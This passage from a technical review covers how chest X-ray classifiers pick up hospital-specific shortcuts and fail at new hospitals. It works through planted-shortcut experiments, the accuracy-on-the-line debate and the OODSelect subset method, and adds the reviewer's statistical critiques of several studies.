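That pattern matters because the worst group could also lose accuracy for a simpler reason. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers the overall rate in the training data, which makes a network less likely to predict pneumonia. Accuracy on sick patients would then fall at both hospitals, even if the network's predictions didn't depend on where an image came from. The shortcut, by contrast, raises accuracy on sick patients at A. The lower overall rate may still contribute to some of the losses, and Compton and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the added hospital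 had much less of the disease than the original.

The networks' internal features contained the information needed to use the shortcut. A simple classifier applied to these features could identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the training data, while the same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. Networks that Compton and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital from the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray were 73% accurate among the four hospitals, where chance is 25%.

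The obvious remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates match. In 45 of the 47 harmful cases, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than adding the second hospital unbalanced, and in 33 of them it also beat training on one hospital. But in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because it threw away data. Over all 108 cases, balancing reduced the share in which adding a second hospital did harm from 43% to 27%.

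Extra data almost always helped with detecting cardiomegaly but often hurt with pneumonia, which was harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on hospital-specific features when the disease gives a weak signal.

These findings are consistent with those of Zech and colleagues, whose joint network had the highest AUC at Indiana of the three networks. Average performance on a new hospital's patients can improve while performance on one group at the source hospitals gets worse, and the two studies used different measures.

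### Choosing a network at one hospital

A developer with data from one hospital must use it to choose a network and hope that the network is also a good choice elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels (cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumothorax and "no finding") and six training methods, including ERM, GroupDRO and DANN. The specialised methods treated demographic groups, not hospitals, as the domains. They then tested the networks on five other collections merged together: CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, one from Vietnam and one of images from Bethesda.

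Networks with higher overall AUC on new MIMIC-CXR patients also had higher overall AUC on the other collections, for every label. This is the accuracy-on-the-line pattern, and it supports using source validation to avoid poor networks. Liu and colleagues found that source accuracy is barely useful for ranking checkpoints that are nearly equally good. The two findings are compatible because a search over many methods and settings includes much larger differences in quality.

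Fairness between groups of patients did not reliably carry over from the training hospital to others. Yang and colleagues measured it by the gap in error rates between groups such as the old and the young. For the three diseases, they used the false-negative rate, which is the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses. For "no finding", they used the share of sick patients whom the network called healthy. The correlation between the gap at the training hospital and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, and weakly positive in 3 more.

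In one example, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate when tested on Stanford's X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that the Stanford tests had not revealed.

Yang and colleagues asked which rule, using only data from the training hospital, would pick the fairest network for other hospitals. They first discarded networks whose AUC was well below that of the best ERM network, then compared eight rules over 42 combinations of external collection, label and attribute. Choosing the network whose features carried the least information about age, sex or race gave smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the training hospital.

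Their p-value for this comparison is about 10⁻⁹³, but with 42 combinations the test they used can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. They probably treated 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The combinations aren't fully independent either, since they share a training hospital and some test images. The direction of the result is plausible, but it is uncertain how far it would hold for networks trained at another hospital.

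Accuracy at held-out hospitals matters in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to validate clinical AI at outside hospitals, as Yang and colleagues noted in 2024.

### Newer models and the remaining gap

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review covering radiology as a whole, found that networks with a strong AUC on internal data lost up to 24% in specificity at outside sites. Lower specificity means more false alarms, as with the joint pneumonia network at Indiana. Sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of these external tests. Training on data from several centres and adding artificially generated images both improved results at outside sites. In one case, the generated images raised the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933.

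Foundation models, which developers pretrain on large and varied sets of images and then adapt to a task, can still encode differences between hospitals. Yang and colleagues used one, pretrained without labels on several chest X-ray collections, to measure how much their datasets differed. Its features for MIMIC-CXR were statistically distinguishable from those for the other collections. With so many images, even a small difference would be significant, and a classifier built on the features could learn to disregard it. But broad pretraining had not removed information about the hospital from the features, so any classifier trained on them could still use it as a shortcut.

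Such a model is harder to test fairly than an ordinary network, because NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest are the obvious datasets for pretraining it. If it has trained on PadChest's images, even without their labels, Alicante is no longer an unseen hospital. A high score there could reflect earlier exposure to the images, as with CLIP and PACS. A convincing test needs a hospital outside the pretraining data, enough sick patients to avoid Indiana's wide intervals, and labels made by the same rule as the training labels.

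## Chest X-rays with an artificial shortcut

When a network does worse at a new hospital, the cause could be a difference in patients, scanners or labels, or it could be a shortcut. Researchers can isolate the effect of a shortcut by adding one to the training images, so they know what it is and which images have it. Mahajan and colleagues did this when they tested MatchDG on chest X-rays.

Their three domains were the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections, and the task was to tell X-rays labelled as pneumonia from the rest. From each collection they drew 800 images for training, 200 for validation and 400 for testing, half of them with pneumonia. In the two source domains, they then moved every image without pneumonia down by a fixed amount, 45 for NIH, 35 for CheXpert and 15 for RSNA (presumably in pixels). They left the source images with pneumonia and all the target images in place.

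### What reading the position does

In the source images, low lungs mean "healthy" and lungs at the usual height mean "pneumonia". A network that relies on this rule fails on the target in three steps:

1. The lungs are at the usual height in all 400 test images, because nobody moved them.
2. The network therefore predicts pneumonia for every patient.
3. It is right about the 200 patients with pneumonia and wrong about the 200 without, so its accuracy is 50%.

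A network that combines the position with real signs of disease would score somewhat higher, but it would still classify too many healthy patients as sick.

Source validation favors models that use the position rule, because the validation images come from the same altered sources. A model that follows the rule could reach nearly 100% accuracy on them, compared with perhaps 60% to 74% for one that ignores it, the range networks achieve when trained and tested on one of these collections. Leave-one-domain-out selection would also favor the rule, since healthy lungs sit lower in every source. IRM doesn't penalize the rule either, because although the size of the shift differs between sources, the shift separates the classes completely in each one, so a single rule ("moved or not") is optimal in both.

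### Scores on the three collections

The table shows the mean accuracy on each target, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets. CSD splits the weights of the final layer into a part common to all domains and parts specific to each, and predicts with only the common part.

| Method | RSNA (%) | CheXpert (%) | NIH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1 (2.9) | 60.9 (0.5) | 53.4 (1.4) |
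| IRM | 57.0 (0.8) | 63.3 (0.3) | 54.6 (0.9) |
| CSD | 58.6 (1.6) | 64.4 (0.9) | 54.7 (0.1) |
| RandMatch | 56.3 (3.4) | 55.3 (2.3) | 53.1 (0.1) |
| MatchDG | 58.2 (1.3) | 59.0 (0.3) | 53.2 (0.7) |
| MDGHybrid | 64.3 (0.8) | 60.6 (0.3) | 57.6 (0.1) |
| ERM trained on the target | 73.8 | 66.5 | 59.9 |

With RSNA as the target, ERM scored 79.8% and 81.8% on its two sources, but 55.1% on RSNA. A network trained only on CheXpert reached 66.5% on CheXpert, and one trained only on NIH reached 59.9% on NIH. ERM's source scores are at least 13 points higher than these single-collection scores, most likely because of the planted shift.

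The task is hard with 800 training images. On the NIH images, even a network trained on the target is only ten points better than guessing. RSNA's images also come from the NIH collection, yet the same kind of network reaches 73.8% on them, probably because radiologists labelled them by looking at the images. When NIH is a source, the test on RSNA therefore measures little besides the planted shift and the difference in labelling.

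MDGHybrid did best on RSNA, probably because of how it pairs images. RandMatch and MatchDG pair only images of the same class, so they pair moved images with moved ones and unmoved images with unmoved ones. A network can give such pairs similar features and still use the position, and neither method beat ERM by much. MDGHybrid also pairs each image with a copy altered by random crops and horizontal flips. A random crop moves the lungs within the frame, so the penalty trains the network to ignore their position.

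This resembles training on rotated images for rotated MNIST, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out because it shows the model the kind of shift it will be tested on. Cropping is standard in image training, so it may not have been chosen with the shift in mind, but it happened to suit this shortcut. MDGHybrid might not do as well against an artificial change in brightness.

The order changes on CheXpert, where CSD and IRM lead, MDGHybrid is level with ERM, and RandMatch is last. ERM was already within six points of the network trained on CheXpert itself, so the other methods had less lost accuracy to recover. Mahajan and colleagues call the X-ray results mixed and suggest that they vary because of the variability of the source images.

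### How much 400 images can show

If a network's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of its score on 400 test images is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The standard deviations in the table do not include this error. Some of them are as small as 0.1 points, less than the quarter of a point that one image is worth. That would be very unlikely if each run had used a fresh set of test images.

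For two methods tested on separate sets of 400 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. A gap would have to be about seven points to be significant at the 5% level, before any variation between runs. Few gaps are that large:

- On RSNA, MDGHybrid leads ERM by 9.2 points. Including the variation between runs, that is about 2.4 standard errors. Its leads over RandMatch (8.0 points) and IRM (7.3) are about two standard errors.
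- On CheXpert, only CSD's and IRM's leads over RandMatch pass the mark, at 9.1 and 8.0 points. The top four methods are within 3.8 points of one another, so their order could be chance.
- On NIH, the largest gap is 4.5 points and none passes. Only MDGHybrid is more than two standard errors above the 50% that guessing would give.

The table allows 45 comparisons between two methods on the same target, so about two would pass by luck even if all the methods were equally good. MDGHybrid's gain over ERM on RSNA is the best supported, since the method was designed to beat ERM.

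The methods probably classified the same images, so a paired test, which uses only the images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, would be more precise. MDGHybrid's lead of 9.2 points over ERM on RSNA is about 37 images. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, exactly one network would be right on about 194 images, and the standard error would again be 3.5 points. If that number were only 80, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points, and the lead would be more than four standard errors. CSD's lead over ERM on CheXpert is 14 images, which would be significant only if exactly one of the two were right on about 50 images or fewer.

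More test images would also reduce the standard error. The RSNA collection has 6,012 pneumonia images and 20,672 others, according to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*. A balanced test on 4,000 of these images would have a standard error of 0.8 points.

### Mixing hospitals and reversing the mix

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, used the hospital as the shortcut. They mixed NIH images with images from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. The NIH supplied 90% of the pneumonia patients in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Each training set had 2,002 images and the test set had 1,144, with about as many healthy patients as sick ones.

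Unlike in the shifted-lungs design, the shortcut here is stronger in one source than in the other, which gives methods such as IRM a difference to detect. In the test, it also points to the wrong label instead of disappearing as it does there.

ERM scored 91.6% in training and 52.7% in the test. GroupDRO scored 53.0% in the test, DANN and VREx 57.7%, and IRM 58.6%. Bellot and van der Schaar's own method, DIRM, scored 63.1%. It penalises differences between the source domains in how the loss changes with the classifier's weights. DIRM's test accuracy depends heavily on when in training the penalty is raised to full strength, and it ranged from 54.1% to 63.8% across the six timings they tried. That range is about twice DIRM's lead over IRM. They say that having to fix the timing in advance could seriously limit the method in practice.

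*Weakly Labeled Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* reports that the Guangzhou patients were between one and five years old, whereas most NIH patients are adults. A network could therefore tell the hospitals apart by chest size. A network that succeeds in this test may have learned to ignore the patient's age more than the scanner or the hospital's markers.

### Cues that vanish and cues that reverse

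A shortcut that is missing from the target domain, like the shifted lungs, lowers accuracy by a limited amount. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 50% on a balanced target, and one that uses only the lungs themselves scores at most 60% to 74% here, so every method in the table has to score within that narrow range. Moving the decision threshold may also recover much of the lost accuracy. If a network adds a score for position to a score for the lungs themselves, position adds the same amount to the total for every target image, so the images keep their order and AUC does not change. ERM's 55.1% could therefore come from a network that has learned something about pneumonia.

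When a cue's correlation with disease reverses, it lowers the scores of sick patients relative to healthy ones, so AUC falls too and a new threshold cannot fix the ranking. Accuracy can also fall far below 50%, as it did on coloured MNIST when the correlation between colour and label was reversed.

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained pneumonia classifiers on a mix in which 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. They reversed these proportions in the test set. ERM scored 89% on held-back images with the training mix and 37% on the reversed mix, well below chance.

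Let a be ERM's accuracy on images whose hospital points to the right label, and c its accuracy on the others. Then

0.9a + 0.1c = 0.89 and 0.1a + 0.9c = 0.37,

which gives a ≈ 0.96 and c ≈ 0.31. If the hospital carried no information, half the images would be of each kind and ERM would score (a + c)/2 = 63%.

Their own method, NuRD, treats the outer border of each image as irrelevant to the diagnosis. It reweights the training images so that the border no longer predicts the label, then penalises features that carry information about the border. The better of two versions scored 75% on the training mix and 61% on the reversed one. The same calculation gives 68% when the hospital is unrelated to the diagnosis. Puli and colleagues also measured 68% on held-back reweighted data.

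NuRD beats ERM by 24 points when the cue reverses and by 5 points when it is uninformative, but trails by 14 points when the cue still holds. The two would tie on a target where the hospital cue matches the right label for about 60% of the images.

A similar calculation for the NIH and Guangzhou images, assuming that the healthy patients had the opposite mix to the sick ones, gives about 73% for ERM and 74% for DIRM when the hospital is uninformative. This estimate is rough, since memorised images may have raised the training scores, but it suggests that most of DIRM's ten-point lead comes from the reversal.

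At a single new hospital, a cue's correlation with disease is more likely to vanish than to reverse, because every image comes from the same place and hospital identity cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The correlation can reverse for a cue such as the scanner if the new hospital has the same two scanner models as the training hospital but uses the opposite one for its sickest patients. Reversal is also the better test of whether a network depends on a cue.

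### Known cues and unknown ones

Planting a shortcut gives researchers a more direct way than comparing accuracies to check whether a method stops a network from using a particular cue. With the shifted lungs, they could move the target images downwards and count how many predictions change from "pneumonia" to "healthy". If the network ignored position, almost none would change.

Accuracy alone can mislead about which features a network has learned, as Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) found in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*. On rotated MNIST, they could check whether a network computes similar features for rotated copies of the same drawing. RandMatch was more accurate than IRM on unseen angles but did worse on this check. The X-rays have no known pairs of the same patient across domains, so they could not run the check there and concluded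 that they had no reliable way to tell which features the networks had learned.

It is much harder to predict how a method will do at a real new hospital from its results on a planted shortcut. The successful methods all had help that suited the planted cue. MDGHybrid trained on crops that move the lungs, DIRM had two sources in which the cue differed in strength, and NuRD's users specified which pixels it should not rely on. A developer preparing for a new hospital may not know whether the network relies on a metal marker, a scanner or the patient's posture. Puli and colleagues point out that a scanner alters the whole image, so removing information about the border may not remove every trace of the scanner.

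Zhang and colleagues also tested engineered shifts, but for X-rays they kept only those made by biased sampling of patients and dropped two others as not clinically meaningful. Tests on real new sources do not require researchers to guess which cue might mislead the network. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) describes a method that was trained on mammograms from three manufacturers' machines and worked well on images from two others. For someone buying a machine from a new manufacturer, that result is more useful than a test with a planted shortcut, although it does not show which cues the network ignored.

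## Averages over the test domain: subsets where better models do worse

Although planted shortcuts can push ERM below chance, on many ordinary benchmarks the networks that do best on the source domains also do best on the target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photos and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose. When they plotted each network's target accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, the points lay close to a rising line across architectures, hyperparameters, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

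The plots use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where one extra point removes a large share of the remaining errors. A set of networks is on the line if some slope a and some small ε satisfy

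|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

for every network f. The line rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative.

A shortcut raises accuracy on the sources and lowers it on the target. If networks differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, those with higher source accuracy would have lower target accuracy. Researchers rarely saw this pattern, so many concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. That conclusion also supports source validation and ERM, because if it holds, any change that improves source accuracy should improve target accuracy too.

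### More varied networks

Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze them, and retrained the final layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers, and they trained 24,000 more with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

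Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, longer training often raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy. The extra classifiers covered a wider range and made this inverse trend obvious. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten frozen networks together, the trend disappeared because differences between the networks hid it.

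They added this falling pattern to four that an earlier large study had found:

| Pattern | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet, clip art and sketches | The shift is mild |
| Vertical line | PACS, sketches and photos | Networks tie on the source but differ on the target, so the source data do not settle which features to use |
| Flat line at low target accuracy | DomainNet, infographics and doodles | The shift is so severe that no network does well |
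| No clear trend | Terra Incognita, two camera locations | Source data leave the choice of features open, and source accuracy varies too |
| Falling line | Camelyon17 | The features that help most on the source do harm on the target |

In four of five further datasets, Teney and colleagues found patterns in which target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. One of the four, Waterbirds, is a weak example of a natural shift, because its designers linked bird type to background in the training data and removed that link in the test data. Another, a set of scientific abstracts classified by subject, has a natural shift, since the test papers come from a different period. Where target accuracy falls in this way, selecting networks by source validation accuracy discards those that do best on the target, as happens with IRM on coloured MNIST.

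Errors in the labels can also reverse the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can together be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. They proved a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions. This matters for chest X-rays because their labels contain many errors.

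### Benchmarks without the harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that the rising line reflects the choice of test data, which in most benchmarks do not include the changes in shortcuts that would harm a network. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it cannot test the robustness researchers use it to test. On this view, ERM's high scores on a misspecified benchmark are not evidence that ERM avoids shortcuts or that shortcuts are harmless.

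Sanmi Koyejo gives an example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. If the target hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, the network will score well there too, and the benchmark will not expose the fault.

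Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that a target domain can expose reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses there or its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise.

Two features are enough to show the idea in symbols. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A real sign of disease has the value yμ plus standard normal noise in every domain. A shortcut has the value yν plus independent standard normal noise in the source, but yν′ plus noise with standard deviation σ′ in the target. A classifier adds the real sign to w times the shortcut and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

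Φ((μ + wν)/√(1 + w²)) on the source and Φ((μ + wν′)/√(1 + w²σ′²)) on the target.

A classifier that ignores the shortcut (w = 0) has accuracy Φ(μ) on both. Relying on the shortcut therefore lowers target accuracy when

(μ + wν′)/√(1 + w²σ′²) < μ.

Take μ = ν = 1. The best classifier on the source has w = 1 and scores 92.1% there, while ignoring the shortcut gives 84.1%. These are the target accuracies of the classifier that uses the shortcut:

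| Shortcut in the target | ν′ | σ′ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker | 0.8 | 1 | 89.8 |
| Same signal, twice the noise | 1 | 2 | 81.4 |
| No relation to the label | 0 | 1 | 76.0 |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0 |

Using the shortcut still gives target accuracy above 84.1% only when the shortcut is slightly weaker in the target domain. A benchmark with that target would favor classifiers that use the shortcut, even though the shortcut has changed. When the shortcut has no relation to the label in the target domain, raising w from 0 to 1 raises source accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% and lowers target accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%, so these classifiers lie on a falling line when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy.

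### Which benchmarks qualify

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. In most of them, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also had higher accuracy on the held-out domain, so the researchers judged only a few datasets suitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. They suggest looking for events that change correlations on their own, such as a pandemic. For example, if a hospital suddenly X-rays many more patients at the bedside, an old link between portable scanners and one disease might break.

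*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark with adjustable shortcuts, makes a similar criticism. It argues that, apart from coloured MNIST, DomainBed's datasets have no explicit correlation between domain and label that reverses at test time, and that other popular datasets, such as Waterbirds, have shortcuts but no unseen domain.

Whether a benchmark qualifies depends on the source domains as well as the target. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports coloured MNIST experiments with an extra domain. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in that domain, accuracy on the worst domain remained far below accuracy on the typical one. When colour mostly disagreed with the label there, the gap was much smaller. In that case the source domains already included a reversal like the one in the −90%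 domain, so colour was a poor guide to the label during training.

Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from clinical data that the choice of test affects how specialised methods compare with ERM. In their engineered shifts, these methods beat ERM significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong and reversed in the test data, where ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they performed well below an ideal ERM model that ignored the shortcut. A better-specified benchmark may therefore reveal differences between the methods without showing that any of them works well.

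A rising line does not prove that shortcuts are harmless or that the benchmark lacks a harmful shift. Suppose that in the example above the shortcut has no relation to the label in the target. Network A has μ = 1 and does not use the shortcut, so it scores 84.1% on both domains. Network B detects the real signs better (μ = 1.5) and uses the shortcut with w = 1. It scores 96.1% on the source and 85.6% on the target, more than A on both, but without the shortcut it would have scored 93.3% on the target. Networks that differ mostly in how well they detect the real signs can therefore lie on a rising line even though the shortcut lowers the target accuracy of some of them by almost eight points.

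The formal definition avoids this problem by requiring the line to hold for every classifier, but researchers can plot only the networks they have trained. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. The plot for DomainNet's doodles is flat and at the bottom, probably because the task is too hard for all of the networks.

### How OODSelect works

A target domain can also contain some images on which a shortcut helps and others on which it hurts. Suppose three networks have source accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% and correctly classify 5, 6 and 7 of ten target images. They might get 3, 2 and 1 right on three of those images, and 2, 4 and 6 right on the other seven. The best network overall is then the worst on the three images, but the overall scores don't show this.

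Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such images:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the source domains. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, some pretrained and some trained from scratch.
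2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-back source data and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each target image. Put a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong.
4. Fix the number of images to select, S, and give each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)².

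The first term in step 5 favours images that better models tend to get wrong and worse models tend to get right. The second keeps the number of selected images close to S. Repeating the procedure for many values of S shows how large the selected subset can be before the correlation stops being negative. The optimiser may not find the best subset, so larger subsets with a negative correlation may exist.

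They used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose the procedure's settings and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The reported figures therefore come from models that were not used to select the images.

### Results on X-rays, sketches and five other targets

The chest X-ray task was to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The sources were CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and a Vietnamese collection, and the target was MIMIC-CXR. The target for PACS was the sketches.

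For each target, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Target | Images or texts | Correlation on all | Largest subset | Share | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
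|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| VLCS (one photo collection) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (one camera location) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
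| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |

In their main analysis of the X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. In their full results, the correlation for a subset of that size is weaker but still clearly negative, at −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14. The negative correlation is much stronger on smaller subsets, at −0.99 on 30,000 X-rays, and disappears quickly on larger ones, with −0.02 on 60,000 and 0.46 on 65,000.

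The result for PACS is weak, because the subset contains only 250 sketches and its correlation is less than two standard errors below zero. Its rank correlation is positive, so models that ranked higher on the sources also tended to rank higher on these sketches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that a small or noisy selection, as for PACS, may not be informative. The weak result fits the earlier finding that PACS has mostly diversity shift and few shortcuts whose relation to the label changes.

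They conclude that outliers do not drive their results, because the rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. The rank correlations do so for the X-rays and most other targets, but not for the sketches or for hospital 5 in Camelyon17, where the rank correlation is 0.28.

### Which patients are in the X-ray subset

The selected X-rays have almost the same disease mix as the whole target domain. Images with no finding make up 39% of the subset and 38% of all the images. This rules out the explanation that the subset is mostly healthy patients and better models do worse on it because they call more patients sick.

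Patients with "Pleural Other", a label for less common problems of the lining of the lungs, are over-represented, at 68% in the subset and 61% in the full target. These can't be shares of all the images, because 68% with a pleural problem and 39% with no finding would add up to more than 100%, so they probably cover only images whose reports mention the condition. The subset also differs significantly from the full target in sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, and the presence of medical devices such as tubes.

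Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest). Their over-representation in the subset is only indirect evidence, since a group can be more common there even if better models do better on the group as a whole. A direct test would plot source accuracy against accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions.

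### Can an optimiser always find a bad subset?

An optimiser choosing among 71,433 images might find some that make good models look bad, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several controls to check whether the search alone could explain their subsets.

The correlation stayed positive in almost all random subsets. It was 0.84 for 55,000 random X-rays and 0.86 for 5,000. Using fewer images therefore does not reverse the pattern by itself.

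To test whether OODSelect merely finds difficult images, its selections can be compared with the images that models most often got wrong. The correlation was −0.93 on the 1,000 X-rays that OODSelect chose. On the 1,000 hardest X-rays it was zero, probably because nearly every model got them wrong, which left no differences to correlate. But when the subset was enlarged to the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44, so the reversed pattern is partly related to difficulty.

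Using separate models for selection and testing rules out the simplest form of overfitting, in which the optimiser finds images that a few particular models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter split, in which no architecture family, such as ResNets, appeared in both groups. The effect on the X-rays weakened but remained. Different kinds of network trained on the same hospitals evidently make some of the same mistakes.

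They also selected the images furthest from the source images in CLIP's features. The correlation on these was often positive, so unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain the effect. OODSelect chose subsets of different sizes independently, and these overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that it tends to select similar images.

Another comparison used vision-language models without training them on the source domains. Their accuracy on the selected images rose with their accuracy on the source images, with correlations of 0.94 for X-rays and 0.78 for PACS. This suggests that the reversal comes from something in the source data rather than in the selected images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not show that vision-language models avoid shortcuts, because both sets of images may be new to these models, or both may have been in their pretraining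 data.

### What the controls leave open

The controls test the subsets on new models but not on new images. To show that the X-ray subset represents a recognisable kind of patient, researchers would need to describe it using half of the target images, then find the same reversal among patients who fit that description in the other half. This is hard for most of the datasets because they include little information about each image. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language and vision models to describe the differences, but the results were unreliable. For example, the descriptions generated for the PACS sketches included "extreme weather conditions".

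Label errors are another possible cause. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a good model will call it healthy and be marked wrong, while a model that guesses will be marked right about half the time. Accuracy on mislabelled images therefore falls as models improve, even if no model relies on a shortcut. Such errors could explain the negative correlation on the hardest X-rays, but so could a shortcut.

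Mislabelled images could not make up most of a subset of 55,000, but they could make better models do worse on it even as a minority. Suppose networks A and B are tested on 100 target images. Both are right or both are wrong on 68, only B is right on 20, and only A is right on 12, so B gets 8 more right overall. Removing the 20 images that only B got right leaves 80 on which B does worse than A, although the two networks differ on only 12 of them.

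It is therefore easy to find a large subset like this for one pair of networks. The X-ray result matters because its subset works for hundreds of new networks, which is harder to achieve because the networks must tend to fail on the same images. Many of the selected images may be ones on which all the models do about equally well, so the 77% does not mean that a better model gives worse diagnoses to 77% of patients.

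The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. It could be −0.99 even if accuracy on the subset fell steadily by a total of one point from the worst model to the best. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warns that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations support the weaker claim that better models tend to do worse on these subsets. At a correlation of −0.3, source accuracy explains only about 9% of the variation in subset accuracy between models, so the best model on the sources may be far from the worst on the subset. The 6% comes from PACS, where the rank correlation is positive.

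In their preprint, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the rising line is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of target example. Their published abstract says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. The X-ray result is strong enough to justify checking a hospital's own patient groups before choosing a network by its average. A developer can do this by comparing a few candidates on labelled local cases within each clinically important group.
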